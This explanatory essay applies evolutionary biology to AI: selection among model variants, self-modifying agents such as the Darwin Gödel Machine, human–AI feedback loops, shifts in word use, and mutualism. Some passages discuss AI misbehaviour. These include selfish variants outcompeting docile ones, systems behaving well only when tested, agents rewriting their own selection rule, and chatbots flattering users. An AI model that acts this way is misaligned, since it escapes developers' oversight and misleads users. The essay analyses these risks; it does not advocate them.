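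A simple model shows how the two kinds of steering combine. Suppose that a selfish variant of an AI system gets 10% more copies in each generation than a docile one, as long as nobody notices what it is. Suppose also that developers detect a share c of the selfish copies in each generation. If they delete those copies, the number of selfish copies relative to docile ones is multiplied each generation by

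1.1 × (1 − c)

Selfish variants die out if this is below 1, which happens when developers catch more than about 9% of them per generation. If developers catch only 5%, the ratio grows by 4.5% per generation, and selfish variants eventually take over.

Now suppose that developers retrain the selfish copies they catch into docile ones, so that they direct the variation as well. If p is the selfish share of the population, its value in the next generation is

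p′ = 1.1(1 − c)p / (1 + 0.1p)

The 9% threshold stays the same. But if developers catch 5%, the selfish share now levels off at 45%, because retraining keeps adding to the docile population. Directing the variation has prevented a complete takeover but has not removed the problem.

Hendrycks expects selfish AI agents to have an advantage over docile ones, while Boudry and Friederich expect them to have a disadvantage, because customers, companies and regulators all prefer docile agents. If Boudry and Friederich are right, selfish variants disappear even if developers catch none of them. If Hendrycks is right, catching a modest share may still be enough to eliminate them, but developers must catch more if the advantage is larger. For example, a selfish variant that gets twice as many copies as a docile one dies out only if developers catch more than half of those copies in every generation.

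### Tierra

Digital populations differ in where their variation comes from and in who selects, and three of them are useful to compare. Tierra, built by the ecologist Thomas Ray around 1990, is a simulated computer full of small programs that copy themselves. Random errors supply the variation. The programs compete for memory and processing time, and the system deletes some of them when memory fills up. Nobody scores the programs or requires them to do anything useful.

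Boudry describes what happened as strikingly similar to life. Parasitic programs appeared that had lost their own copying instructions and used their neighbors' instead. Other programs then exploited the parasites, and arms races and deception followed. Ray set the rules of this world, much as Spiegelman's group chose what went into the test tube, but he didn't choose which programs survived.

This is blind selection in a sandbox, and it produced the kind of behavior that Hendrycks fears. The result also supports Boudry and Friederich's account of the conditions under which such behavior evolves, because the programs had no users to please and could succeed only by copying themselves.

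### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never available in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing.

Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software that lets the model read and edit files. The language model never changes, but the agent can rewrite the software around it. In each round the system does the following:

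1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent looks at the record of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included more precise editing tools and making several attempts, then choosing the best. They still helped when the researchers swapped in a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

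The archive mattered because progress wasn't steady. Twice on the way to the best SWE-bench agent, a new version scored worse than its parent but had better descendants. When the researchers always built on the latest version, one bad change made later improvements harder. Progress also faded quickly when the original agent, rather than improved agents, wrote all the changes.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see the system as a step toward evolution that people don't control. Boudry points out that people set the tests, and he is right about the version that Zhang and colleagues built. An AI system decided what to change, but people defined what counted as better and wrote the rule for choosing parents, which the agents could not edit. This is guided selection, even though nobody picked the parents by hand.

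### Two million models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the largest public repository of AI models. Anyone can download a model there, train it further (fine-tuning) and upload the result. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used the links between original and adapted models to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models on the site. In place of DNA, they used each model's metadata, a short record of details including its license, languages and task.

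Related models had more similar records than unrelated ones, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random mutation would make each model more like its parent than like its sibling. Suppose that 70% of children change some trait, so each child matches its parent 30% of the time. If every change is different, two siblings match only when neither has changed, which happens 9% of the time. If all the changes go the same way, siblings also match when both have changed, which raises the total to 58%. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the changes on Hugging Face are both fast and directed.

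Most of the changes followed a trend. About 15% of the fine-tuned models had a different license from their parent, usually a more permissive one, and some of the new licenses appeared to break the terms of the old ones. Models that listed many languages had children that listed few, most often English. Documentation shrank by about half from parent to child.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that the market and developers' habits push models in these directions. Automatically generated documentation may also be part of the explanation. About 30% of adapted models have documentation labeled as automatically generated, and sibling models whose makers used the same software could have similar records for that reason alone. The study compared descriptions of models, not their weights or behavior, so it can't show whether the models are becoming more or less selfish.

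The trends are differences between parent and child models, so they are evidence that people direct the variation, but they don't show which variants reproduce more. Reproduction is uneven. One IBM model had 18 children, only two of which had children of their own. But thousands of developers choose which models to adapt, each for their own purposes. Boudry compares this kind of situation to the early history of crops and dogs, when many people bred them without a common plan. Darwin called it "unconscious selection" when people changed a breed merely by keeping the animals they liked best. That describes Hugging Face fairly well, because developers make each choice deliberately but nobody chose the overall result.

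The trees also show that developers merge two models into one much less often than they adapt a single parent model. Weights therefore pass down mostly as genes do in organisms with one parent, although a family tree of weights would not show borrowed ideas or training methods.

### What engineers cannot see

To steer either variation or selection, engineers need to know what they have made. They choose the training data and decide which answers to reward, but they mostly can't tell from the finished weights how the model will behave. This weakens their control over variation, because they don't know exactly what their choices produced. They can still select among the resulting models, but only by testing them.

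Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. The results were sometimes bad, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, but ignorance of genetics didn't make the breeders' selection blind.

Breeders guide only the traits they can see. A breeder who picks potatoes for size does not select against poison until someone falls ill. Similarly, selecting AI systems by testing guides only the traits the tests measure. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests for their own system leave out something important, such as safety, self-improvement could make flaws in that area worse with each generation.

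A hidden trait that has no effect on test scores will drift in no particular direction. A hidden fault that raises the score is worse, because selection favors it. Hendrycks notes that when people rate an AI system's answers, they reward what they believe to be true. If the system knows more than they do, they may rate a pleasing falsehood above an unwelcome truth, and so select against honesty even though they want it.

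An AI system might also recognize that it is being tested and behave well only then. Boudry and Friederich find this argument close to circular, since a system that hides its selfishness must already have some. But natural selection never explains where the first variant comes from. A slight tendency to behave better under observation could arise by accident in training and would survive tests that remove only the visibly bad systems. Boudry and Friederich make a stronger point when they ask why such a tendency would grow over many generations without developers noticing and responding. In the model above, this is the question of whether c stays high enough. Good tests and honest reporting of incidents would raise c, while a system that gets better at recognizing tests would lower it.

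### When AI does the designing

Boudry and Friederich expect self-improving AI to be less subject to natural selection than today's systems. They argue that an intelligent system would plan its own development and that a superintelligent one would have no reason to rely on blind trial and error.

A single AI system that rewrites its own code can change without evolving in the Darwinian sense. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* uses Lewontin's distinction between transformational explanations, which describe how an individual changes during its life, and variational explanations, which describe how a population changes because some of its members outreproduce others. Only variational explanations are Darwinian. The AI system changes as a person does by studying, which need not involve selection.

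But foresight was only part of Boudry and Friederich's reason for expecting AI to be docile. They also assumed that people would do the selecting and would want docile AI. If an AI system does the selecting, it may have more foresight than any human breeder, but it will use that foresight to pursue its own goals. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI could still bring about a catastrophe in this way, but they argue that natural selection would not be the cause. This distinction helps to diagnose the danger but does little to reduce it.

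Suppose there are many AI designers and each plans its successors carefully, but only some aim to make as many successors as possible. After a few generations, most designers will descend from that group, even if nobody planned this outcome. Careful design within every company or AI system is therefore compatible with blind selection among them. Lewontin discusses a comparable case, a fungus in which selection itself works at two levels. A mutant particle inside the fungus's cells multiplies at the expense of the normal version, but a fungus left with only the mutant dies.

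Whether AI systems that design other AIs make the process less Darwinian therefore depends on how many there are and whether anything restrains the ones that multiply fastest. A single dominant system would nearly end natural selection, but one system outside human control would then do all the planning. Competition among many systems could bring back blind selection.

Researchers have begun to let AI systems control more of the process. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could not change the rule that determined which of them reproduced. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descent is.

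Selection stays guided in such systems as long as people set the tests and the agents can't change how the results are used. If an agent could rewrite the rule for choosing parents, a version that rewrote it in its own favor would leave the most offspring, however badly it scored. Selection would then be blind, even if an intelligent system had deliberately written every line of code. It would help to build in a part that the agents can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

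## Do humans change in response to AI, and how fast?

Selection among AI systems, whether guided or blind, is not enough for coevolution, because people have to change too. They could change genetically, over many generations, or culturally, within months or years. Researchers have measured some cultural change, but genetic change is probably far too slow to keep up with AI.

### The feedback loop

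The loop that Pedreschi and colleagues describe is a useful place to start. Their main example is recommenders, the systems that suggest videos, products, routes or answers:

1. Users make choices on a platform, which records them.
2. The platform trains its recommender on those records.
3. The recommender's suggestions influence what users choose next.
4. The new choices go into the next round of training.

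Librarians and television advertisements influenced people's choices before AI recommenders did. Pedreschi and colleagues think the process is faster than ever with AI, because platforms can retrain a recommender with little or no human oversight.

Such a loop can make a small difference grow. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation of software that sends police officers wherever it predicts the most crime. Officers find crime where they patrol, and their reports go back into the software, which sends more officers to the same districts. Eventually the simulated pattern of crime no longer resembles the historical one. This can happen even if nobody commits more or fewer crimes, so a runaway loop is not in itself evidence that people have changed.

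There is better evidence that recommenders change what people choose. On one music service, users who saw recommendations bought more items, and their purchases became more alike. *Social Physics* (2026) calls this kind of result a "diversity paradox", in which each person's choices become more varied while the population's choices as a whole become less varied. Suppose a hundred listeners each play a different obscure band. If a recommender leads them all to play the same five famous bands instead, each listener hears five bands rather than one, but the group's total falls from a hundred to five.

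To observe the whole loop, researchers would need to know what a platform recommended in each round, how users reacted, and how the platform retrained its system on those reactions. Pedreschi and colleagues report that the available data typically cover only users' choices, and that outsiders don't know how often platforms retrain. Most evidence about the whole loop therefore comes from mathematical models and simulations. In one model, a recommender with perfect accuracy narrows users' interests quickly, while some randomness in users' choices or a larger pool of items slows this down.

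### Bias that grows on its way through an AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes a small laboratory version of such a loop. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces, with each set shown for half a second, and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

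Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as more sad. Finally, a new group of people did the task, and could change each answer after seeing the network's. Before this group worked with the network, they chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, they learned its bias, and the first answers they gave, before seeing the network's, were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average and 61% in the last block of trials.

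The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on labels that were accurate except for a three-point bias toward "more sad", its bias stayed at three points. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time. If the labels contain no other usable pattern, the best way to predict them is to always give the more common answer. People who learned from the first group's answers didn't exaggerate the bias in this way.

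The AI learned from one group of people and influenced a second group, but no second network then learned from the second group. Human bias roughly doubled between the first group and the second, from about three points to about six, which suggests that it could keep growing if the cycle were repeated. But people who did the task without AI lost most of their bias with practice, and Glickman and Sharot found that an accurate AI improved people's judgments. Whether the bias would keep growing probably depends on how often people can check their answers against something other than the AI.

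### Words that ChatGPT likes

Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words unusually often, such as "delve", "showcase" and "meticulous". These words soon became more common in scientific writing, but that could be because people pasted in ChatGPT's text. Unscripted speech is a better test of whether people's own vocabulary has changed, because they can't paste text into it.

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for words that ChatGPT favors in 824,634 podcast episodes, which were screened for spontaneous talk and now run to April 2026. They estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by combining data on other words that ChatGPT neither favors nor avoids, and whose popularity had followed the same course before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release,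 "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than estimated. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common than estimated, 13 of them clearly so.

An experiment with 496 people provides evidence that a chatbot's word choice can change the words people use afterwards. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot, and the researchers randomly assigned which of two synonyms it used, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

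*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found that words AI uses especially often had become moderately more common in unscripted speech, but was more cautious about the cause. Many of the words were already spreading, so AI may have amplified an existing trend. The comparison words and the experiment in the podcast study address much of this objection, but they don't show how many speakers got the words from a chatbot and how many from other people.

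The later decline of "delve" is more relevant to coevolution than its rise. Its use peaked around the middle of 2024, then fell to 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in a sample from all categories. By then the press and social media were discussing the word as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's later models also used it less than people do. If speakers had only heard the word less often, their use of it should have returned to roughly the old level. It fell further, so some of them were probably avoiding it.

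This is about as close to reciprocal change as the evidence gets. A model's habits changed how people spoke, people reacted, and the company changed its models. Yakura and colleagues interpret OpenAI's change as a reaction too, but the timing alone can't prove that. The case is also small, and "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, have stayed more common than before.

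### Endoscopists with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, AI software can mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen. Doctors who get used to the help might look less carefully without it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues tested this in 2025 with records from 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced the software. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

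The study covered 1,443 procedures but had no control group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger Norwegian trial that found no such loss. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. The table gives the share in which they found a polyp of at least five millimeters.

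| Endoscopists | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the software. After its removal, they were not clearly better or worse than at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

The two studies are hard to fully reconcile. In Poland, experienced doctors' odds of finding an adenoma after the software arrived were 0.69 times their odds before. The corresponding figure for polyps among the experienced Norwegian doctors was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes a loss as large as the Polish one, but not a smaller loss. Deskilling may happen in some hospitals, but nobody yet knows how common it is.

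Both studies measured only AI's influence on doctors. Pedersen and colleagues used one version of the software throughout, so it could not adapt to the doctors. Even a confirmed loss of skill would therefore show that AI changes people, but not that people and AI coevolve.

### Could AI change human genes?

In 2024 the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, of UNSW Sydney, published a paper on how AI might affect human genetic evolution. He summarized it in an article that Worldcrunch republished. Brooks compares the process to the early domestication of dogs, in which people drove away or killed the more aggressive wolves without intending to breed a new animal. He suggests several possible effects:

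- Human brains might become smaller, with less memory of their own, because AI would store so much for us. Smaller brains would also make birth safer.
- If AI harmed people by capturing their attention, they might evolve a stronger resistance to social media and to content designed to make them angry.
- Artificial friends and lovers might make people warier of anyone they meet through a screen, or might leave our descendants less lonely without human company.

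Brooks calls such forecasting "a mug's game", and accepts that AI's direct effects on people alive today are the more immediate concern.

These predictions all require AI to cause some people to have more surviving children than others, which is a demanding condition. If everyone relies on AI to remember things, a good memory may stop being an advantage, but that doesn't lead people with smaller brains to have more children. Smaller heads could have that effect by making births safer, but Caesarean sections have already made large heads much less dangerous. Artificial companions seem a more plausible cause of selection, because they could directly affect who has children. If people who preferred a chatbot to a partner had fewer children, any inherited tendency toward that preference would become rarer.

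Breeders have a standard formula for how quickly selection of this kind works, known as the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S, the strength of selection, is the difference between the parents' average for a trait, weighted by how many children each parent has, and the average of their whole generation. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences of the kind parents pass on. R, the response, is the resulting change in the average from one generation to the next.

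Suppose that a trait has a heritability of 0.3 and that S is 0.1 standard deviations. This is fairly strong selection. It would occur, for example, if people above the average for the trait had about 29% more children than people below it. Then

R = 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 standard deviations per generation

A human generation lasts about 27 years, so the change is roughly 0.001 standard deviations a year. If the trait varied as much as men's height, which has a standard deviation of about seven centimeters, the average would shift by two millimeters per generation. A shift of one standard deviation would take about 900 years.

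This conclusion holds even if the assumptions are far off. With a heritability of 0.6 and S at 0.5, a change of one full standard deviation would still take 90 years, and an S that large would require people above the average to have more than four times as many children as people below it.

Selection would also have to keep favoring the same traits. The artificial companions of 2026 will not exist in 2053, when today's babies will be about the average age at which people have children. If developers replace their models every six months, one human generation will span 54 generations of models. A trait that made people vulnerable to one model might make no difference with the next.

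In *Becoming human in the age of AI*, Högberg (2026) is more optimistic about human adaptation and describes people as well equipped to coevolve with AI. The argument relies mainly on plasticity, the brain's capacity to change as a person learns and uses tools, and it seems right about speed. Evolution can be much slower. In one of Högberg's examples, the capacities for attention that complex skills such as bowhunting require may have taken about 60,000 years, from about 160,000 to 100,000 years ago, to reach their modern range, which is more than 2,000 human generations. But plasticity doesn't guarantee that people adapt well, since it also allowed the participants in the face experiment to learn a network's mistake.

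### How fast AI changes

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures their abilities by the length of the tasks they can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define an AI system's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. The best systems in 2025 had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and that horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, a rate at which the horizon grows about tenfold a year.

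In a year, the length of task that AI can complete grows roughly tenfold, while fairly strong selection would change a human trait by about a thousandth of a standard deviation. These changes are measured in different units, so it would be meaningless to say that AI evolves some number of times faster than people. We can only compare how long each process takes to make a large difference, which is within a year for AI and centuries for human evolution.

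There are good reasons to be careful with the AI figure:

- METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours.
- Equal multiples aren't equal gains. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.
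- Real work may be harder than the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons inside OpenAI and Google are dozens of times shorter than estimates based on METR's trend, and that OpenAI's has grown much more slowly than the trend implies.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data on AI time horizons in several ways. The estimated doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although the horizons themselves were less certain.

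These disputes matter a great deal for forecasts of AI capabilities but barely affect the comparison with human genes. Even if the true doubling time were three years, ten times METR's estimate, the horizon would still double nine times in one human generation.

A bigger problem is that a time horizon measures ability, while coevolution concerns the traits of AI that affect people and change in response to them, such as how much a chatbot flatters its users or which words it favors. Nobody publishes a doubling time for flattery, but the history of "delve" gives a rough idea of how fast such traits change. OpenAI's models overused the word, then largely dropped it within three years of ChatGPT's release. That is much slower than METR's trend but still far too fast for human genetic evolution to match.

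### How slow hosts keep up with fast parasites

Two populations can coevolve even when one changes much faster than the other, and biology has many examples. Some bacteria can divide every 20 minutes, while the people they infect take decades to reproduce. If people could respond only through changes in the genes they pass on, bacteria would have hundreds of thousands of generations to adapt before people had one.

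People and other vertebrates get around this with an immune system that evolves inside the body. As certain white blood cells develop, they shuffle pieces of their own genes at random, so each builds a slightly different receptor. The body kills most of the cells whose receptors attack its own tissue. When a new microbe arrives, a few of the remaining cells have receptors that bind it, and those cells multiply. Some of them mutate as they divide, and the cells that bind the microbe best leave the most descendants. This process meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, and its generations last hours. After the infection, some of the successful cells survive for years and respond faster if the microbe returns.

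Sexual reproduction helps on a longer timescale. It reshuffles the parents' genes, so children differ from their parents and from each other, and a parasite adapted to the most common kind of host does less well in the others. Parasites may then adapt to whichever hosts become common next, and biologists call this continuing pursuit Red Queen dynamics. Crops grown as clones lack this protection. The Gros Michel banana dominated the export trade in the early twentieth century until a soil fungus ruined its plantations. The plants were genetically identical, so a fungus that could infect one could infect the rest.

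In both cases, the host's inherited genes change more slowly than the parasite's. In the immune system, however, those genes produce cells that can change quickly. The relevant generation time is therefore that of the fastest-reproducing part of the host that can respond usefully, which in humans is a white blood cell rather than a whole person.

Unequal generation times rule out genetic coevolution between humans and AI on any timescale that matters for current decisions about AI, but they don't by themselves invalidate the analogy with coevolving species. Whether a faster kind of coevolution is possible depends on whether people have something that works like an immune system against AI.

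### Culture, law and institutions as an immune system

Culture, law and institutions are the obvious candidates for the role of immune system, and all of them change much faster than genes. But an immune system must also detect a threat, favor the responses that work against it, and remember them.

Some human responses to AI take only months or a few years. Speakers took up "delve" and turned against it in about two years. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority blocked it under an existing privacy law. OpenAI added privacy information and an age check, and the service returned about a month later. The regulator and OpenAI responded to each other within months, without any biological evolution.

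New laws take longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT came out during the negotiations, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. Over those 40 months, a time horizon that doubled every seven months would have grown about fiftyfold.

Medical research can also be slow. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial began in November 2021, and its results appeared in June 2026. By then, doctors may well have been using newer software than the version it tested.

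The comparison with immunity suggests that laws can change more slowly than AI if legislators set up agencies that keep pace with it, just as human genes can change more slowly than bacteria because the immune system adapts quickly. The Italian authority was fast because it could apply its general powers to a product that nobody had in mind when the law was written. An agency that can test new models and order changes would be closer to an immune system than a statute that lists the dangers of today's models.

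A more serious weakness is that culture and law mostly respond to what people notice, while white blood cells can respond to a microbe whether or not anyone knows it is there. In the picture-guessing experiment, 97% of participants didn't notice the chatbot's vocabulary, and they adopted it anyway. Glickman and Sharot likewise report that people are often unaware of how much an AI influences them, which makes them more susceptible. The backlash against "delve" came once people had learned to recognize it, so an influence with no recognizable sign might never provoke a response.

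People may also favor the wrong response. A white blood cell multiplies if it binds the microbe, which is usually good for the body, but habits and products spread largely because people like them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that flattering answers are common among leading AI models. Such answers can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, yet people trust and prefer the AI that gives them. If developers train on these preferences, the feedback loop will reward flattery despite the harm it can do.

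AI may also weaken the protection that comes from variety. Countries, professions and families respond to AI in different ways, so one group's habits or rules may catch a problem that another's miss, much as a parasite of one host may fail in the next. But a few companies supply most of the chatbots. Yakura and colleagues compare this to broadcasting, with many people connected to a few sources, and warn that it could reduce the variety on which cultural evolution depends. If recommenders and chatbots make people more alike, one fault could affect many of them at once, as the fungus did with the bananas.

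Even a good immune system can fail against something new. Frogs have white blood cells and reproduce sexually, and the chytrid fungus still devastated them. Vertebrate immunity took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and animals whose defenses failed often died without offspring. Legal systems have no comparable history with AI, so the success of immune systems is weak evidence that institutions will cope. The institutions' own record would be better evidence, such as how long it takes to discover a harmful trait in a deployed model and how long it then takes to remove it.

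Some of the fastest responses may come from AI itself, such as systems that watch other AI systems for signs of trouble. These monitors can work as fast as the systems they watch, as white blood cells do with the threats they respond to. But a white blood cell carries nearly the same genes as the rest of the body and usually dies when the body dies, so harming the body would do little to spread its genes. An AI monitor has no comparable tie to the people it protects, so its developers would have to make it trustworthy in some other way.

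## When is the relation between humans and AI a symbiosis?

A fig tree and its wasp are unrelated, but neither species can survive without the other. The wasp pollinates the tree, and its larvae feed inside the figs. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) took this pair as the model for how people and computers might one day work together.

The proposal came partly from Licklider's record of his own working hours in 1957, which showed that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. For example, to compare six studies of how well people understand speech over noise, he spent several hours converting their results to a common measure, and then saw the answer in seconds. In the partnership he imagined, computers would do this preparatory work, while people set the goals, proposed the hypotheses and judged the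 results. He expected the partnership to be temporary, lasting perhaps 10, 15 or even 500 years, because machines would probably outdo the human brain at most kinds of thinking eventually.

Licklider defined symbiosis as a "cooperative" living together of two dissimilar organisms, adding the word "cooperative" to a definition he quoted from another source. The addition narrows symbiosis to mutualism, in which both sides benefit, and writers on AI have mostly used the term his way since. This is a problem in arguments, because anyone who calls the relation between humans and AI a symbiosis then assumes the mutual benefit they need to show.

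Even figs and their wasps don't cooperate unconditionally. In some American fig species, wasps sometimes lay their eggs without delivering any pollen. According to *Fig abscission as a defense mechanism of Ficus trees against parasitism*, the trees put less food into unpollinated figs, so fewer and smaller wasps emerge, and some species drop those figs altogether. *Ficus microcarpa*, however, doesn't drop more figs when cheating wasps are present.

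### The problem of cheats

Mutualisms are abundant, even though in theory they should collapse. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* calls this the "paradox of mutualism". Suppose a plant gives a fungus sugar in exchange for minerals. A mutant fungus that takes the sugar but delivers fewer minerals keeps more resources for itself, so it should spread until the partnership collapses. The usual explanations of cooperation don't resolve the paradox. Natural selection can favor helping relatives, but a plant and a fungus are not relatives. Returning favors works only if the partners recognize each other and remember their past exchanges.

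Companies and their customers can do both, so in this respect they are better placed to cooperate than most mutualists.

The paradox is also a little overstated. *Carbon allocation and competition maintain variation in plant root mutualisms* points out that cheats and honest partners often coexist over long evolutionary periods. It is therefore more useful to ask how much cheating a partnership allows than whether it will survive. Even when a mutualism survives, the partners' interests may be less aligned than people imagine. *The importance of spatial heterogeneity and self-restraint on mutualism stability* (Wang, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) combined 96 studies and found no significant correlation between the two partners' reproductive success. It would therefore be rash to treat an AI company's growth as evidence that its users are thriving.

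### Who is the user's partner?

The partner of a person who uses an AI service might be the model, the company that runs it, or both. The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks have raised the same problem about smartphones. In a passage that Downes (2025) quotes, they write that a phone's activity reflects "at least in part, the goals and desires of the companies" behind it.

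A model and the company that makes it don't always benefit from the same things. An organism benefits from a mutualism by leaving more offspring. For a model, the nearest counterpart is that people keep copying it and build successors from it. For a company, it is profit. If a company retires a popular model because it costs too much to run, the model has not benefited from its users' loyalty.

At present the company decides what to train, what to charge and when to replace the model, so the relevant comparison is between the company's gains and the user's. But a company consists of people, so the relation looks more like trade than like a partnership between species. The biology of cheating still applies, because it requires only two parties with different interests. A model would be a partner in its own right if its behavior affected how many copies of it existed without the company's decision,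 as a feral AI's behavior would.

### What keeps partners honest

Biologists have found several things that can stabilize a mutualism, and they apply to AI services to very different degrees.

A symbiont that passes only from parent to offspring prospers only when its host has offspring, so it gains little by harming the host. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* describes such strict inheritance as very rare, except in some parasites and in structures inside cells, such as mitochondria. More often, offspring end up with roughly the same partners as their parents. AI services have nothing comparable, because a company can win customers through advertising, employers and schools, and its income doesn't depend on whether those customers have children.

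Hosts can also choose their partners. *Hosts winnow symbionts with multiple layers of absolute and conditional discrimination mechanisms* distinguishes partner choice, which happens before any exchange, from sanctions, in which a host gives less to partners that prove less useful. People can choose among several chatbots, and switching is easy at first. But they can only choose well if they can tell which chatbot is good for them, and they tend to prefer the ones that flatter them. They also have less choice once a chatbot holds years of their notes and conversations, or once their employer has picked one for everybody.

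Users can impose sanctions by canceling or by using a service less. Whether this deters a company depends on how many of them do it. Let r be the monthly profit from one user, and suppose that a change to the service harms users but adds g to the profit from each one who stays. If a share q of users leave because of the change, it pays whenever

(1 − q)(r + g) > r, or equivalently q < g / (r + g)

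With r at $10 and g at $2, the change raises profit only if fewer than one user in six leaves. If half the users notice the harm and a fifth of those leave, q is 10% and the company's profit rises by 8%. If every user noticed, q would be 20% and profit would fall by 4%. Users who notice the harm are equally willing to leave in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how many notice it.

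Finally, benefits can return to the giver. A plant that gets more minerals grows larger and has more sugar to share, so a fungus that supplies more minerals does better later. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* presents a model in which this feedback is enough to keep a mutualism stable without punishment of cheats, at least under some circumstances.

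The relation is closest to symbiosis when a business pays for AI by the task. The business can check its accounts to see whether the AI is helping it grow, and buy more if it is. The feedback is weaker when someone pays a flat monthly fee, because the AI company earns the same whether or not the service improves that person's life. It may be weakest for free services that sell advertising, which earn more when people spend more time on them, whatever the reason. "Mutualism" may therefore be a fair description of the relation with the business but an optimistic one for free services funded by advertising, even if both use the same model.

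### Red and green bacteria

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that people and their AI devices could become a single evolutionary individual, which reproduces and undergoes selection as a unit. Separate organisms have merged in this way before, when two kinds of microbe joined to form the ancestor of animal and plant cells. One of them became the mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy.

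It is hard to explain how such a merger starts, because natural selection can improve the way a pair of partners reproduces together only once pairs vary, have offspring and pass on their traits. Rainey's answer is that the surroundings can supply these properties before the partners have evolved them, an idea known as ecological scaffolding. For example, mats of microbes might grow around widely spaced reeds in a pond. When one mat dies, cells from another drift over and colonize the empty reed, so the second mat has in effect reproduced. The spacing of the reeds makes this possible even though the cells have evolved no means of reproducing as a group.

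Rainey illustrates the idea with an experiment on two strains of bacteria that differ only in whether they glow red or green:

1. Researchers put equal numbers of both strains into 60 small wells. A balanced mixture looks yellow.
2. After 48 hours, they kept the 30 wells closest to yellow and discarded the rest.
3. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each of the 30 wells, and used each sample to start a new well.
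4. They repeated this for 35 cycles, or about 70 days.

In a comparison group, researchers picked the 30 wells at random. Green cells grow faster than red ones, and by the end they had taken over every well in this group. Even a modest advantage would be enough, since a 20% gain on the red cells in each cycle would turn equal numbers into a ratio of about 590 to 1 after 35 cycles. In the main group, the communities stayed yellow because selection among wells overcame selection among cells.

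This worked while the researchers kept choosing. Rainey expects that if they continued, the two strains would evolve ways to keep each other in balance, and the researchers could then stop choosing. For example, a red cell that sticks to green ones might appear, making both more likely to end up in the same sample. That second step would turn two partners into one individual, but the support for it comes from mathematical models, not from the experiment.

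### Could families inherit an AI?

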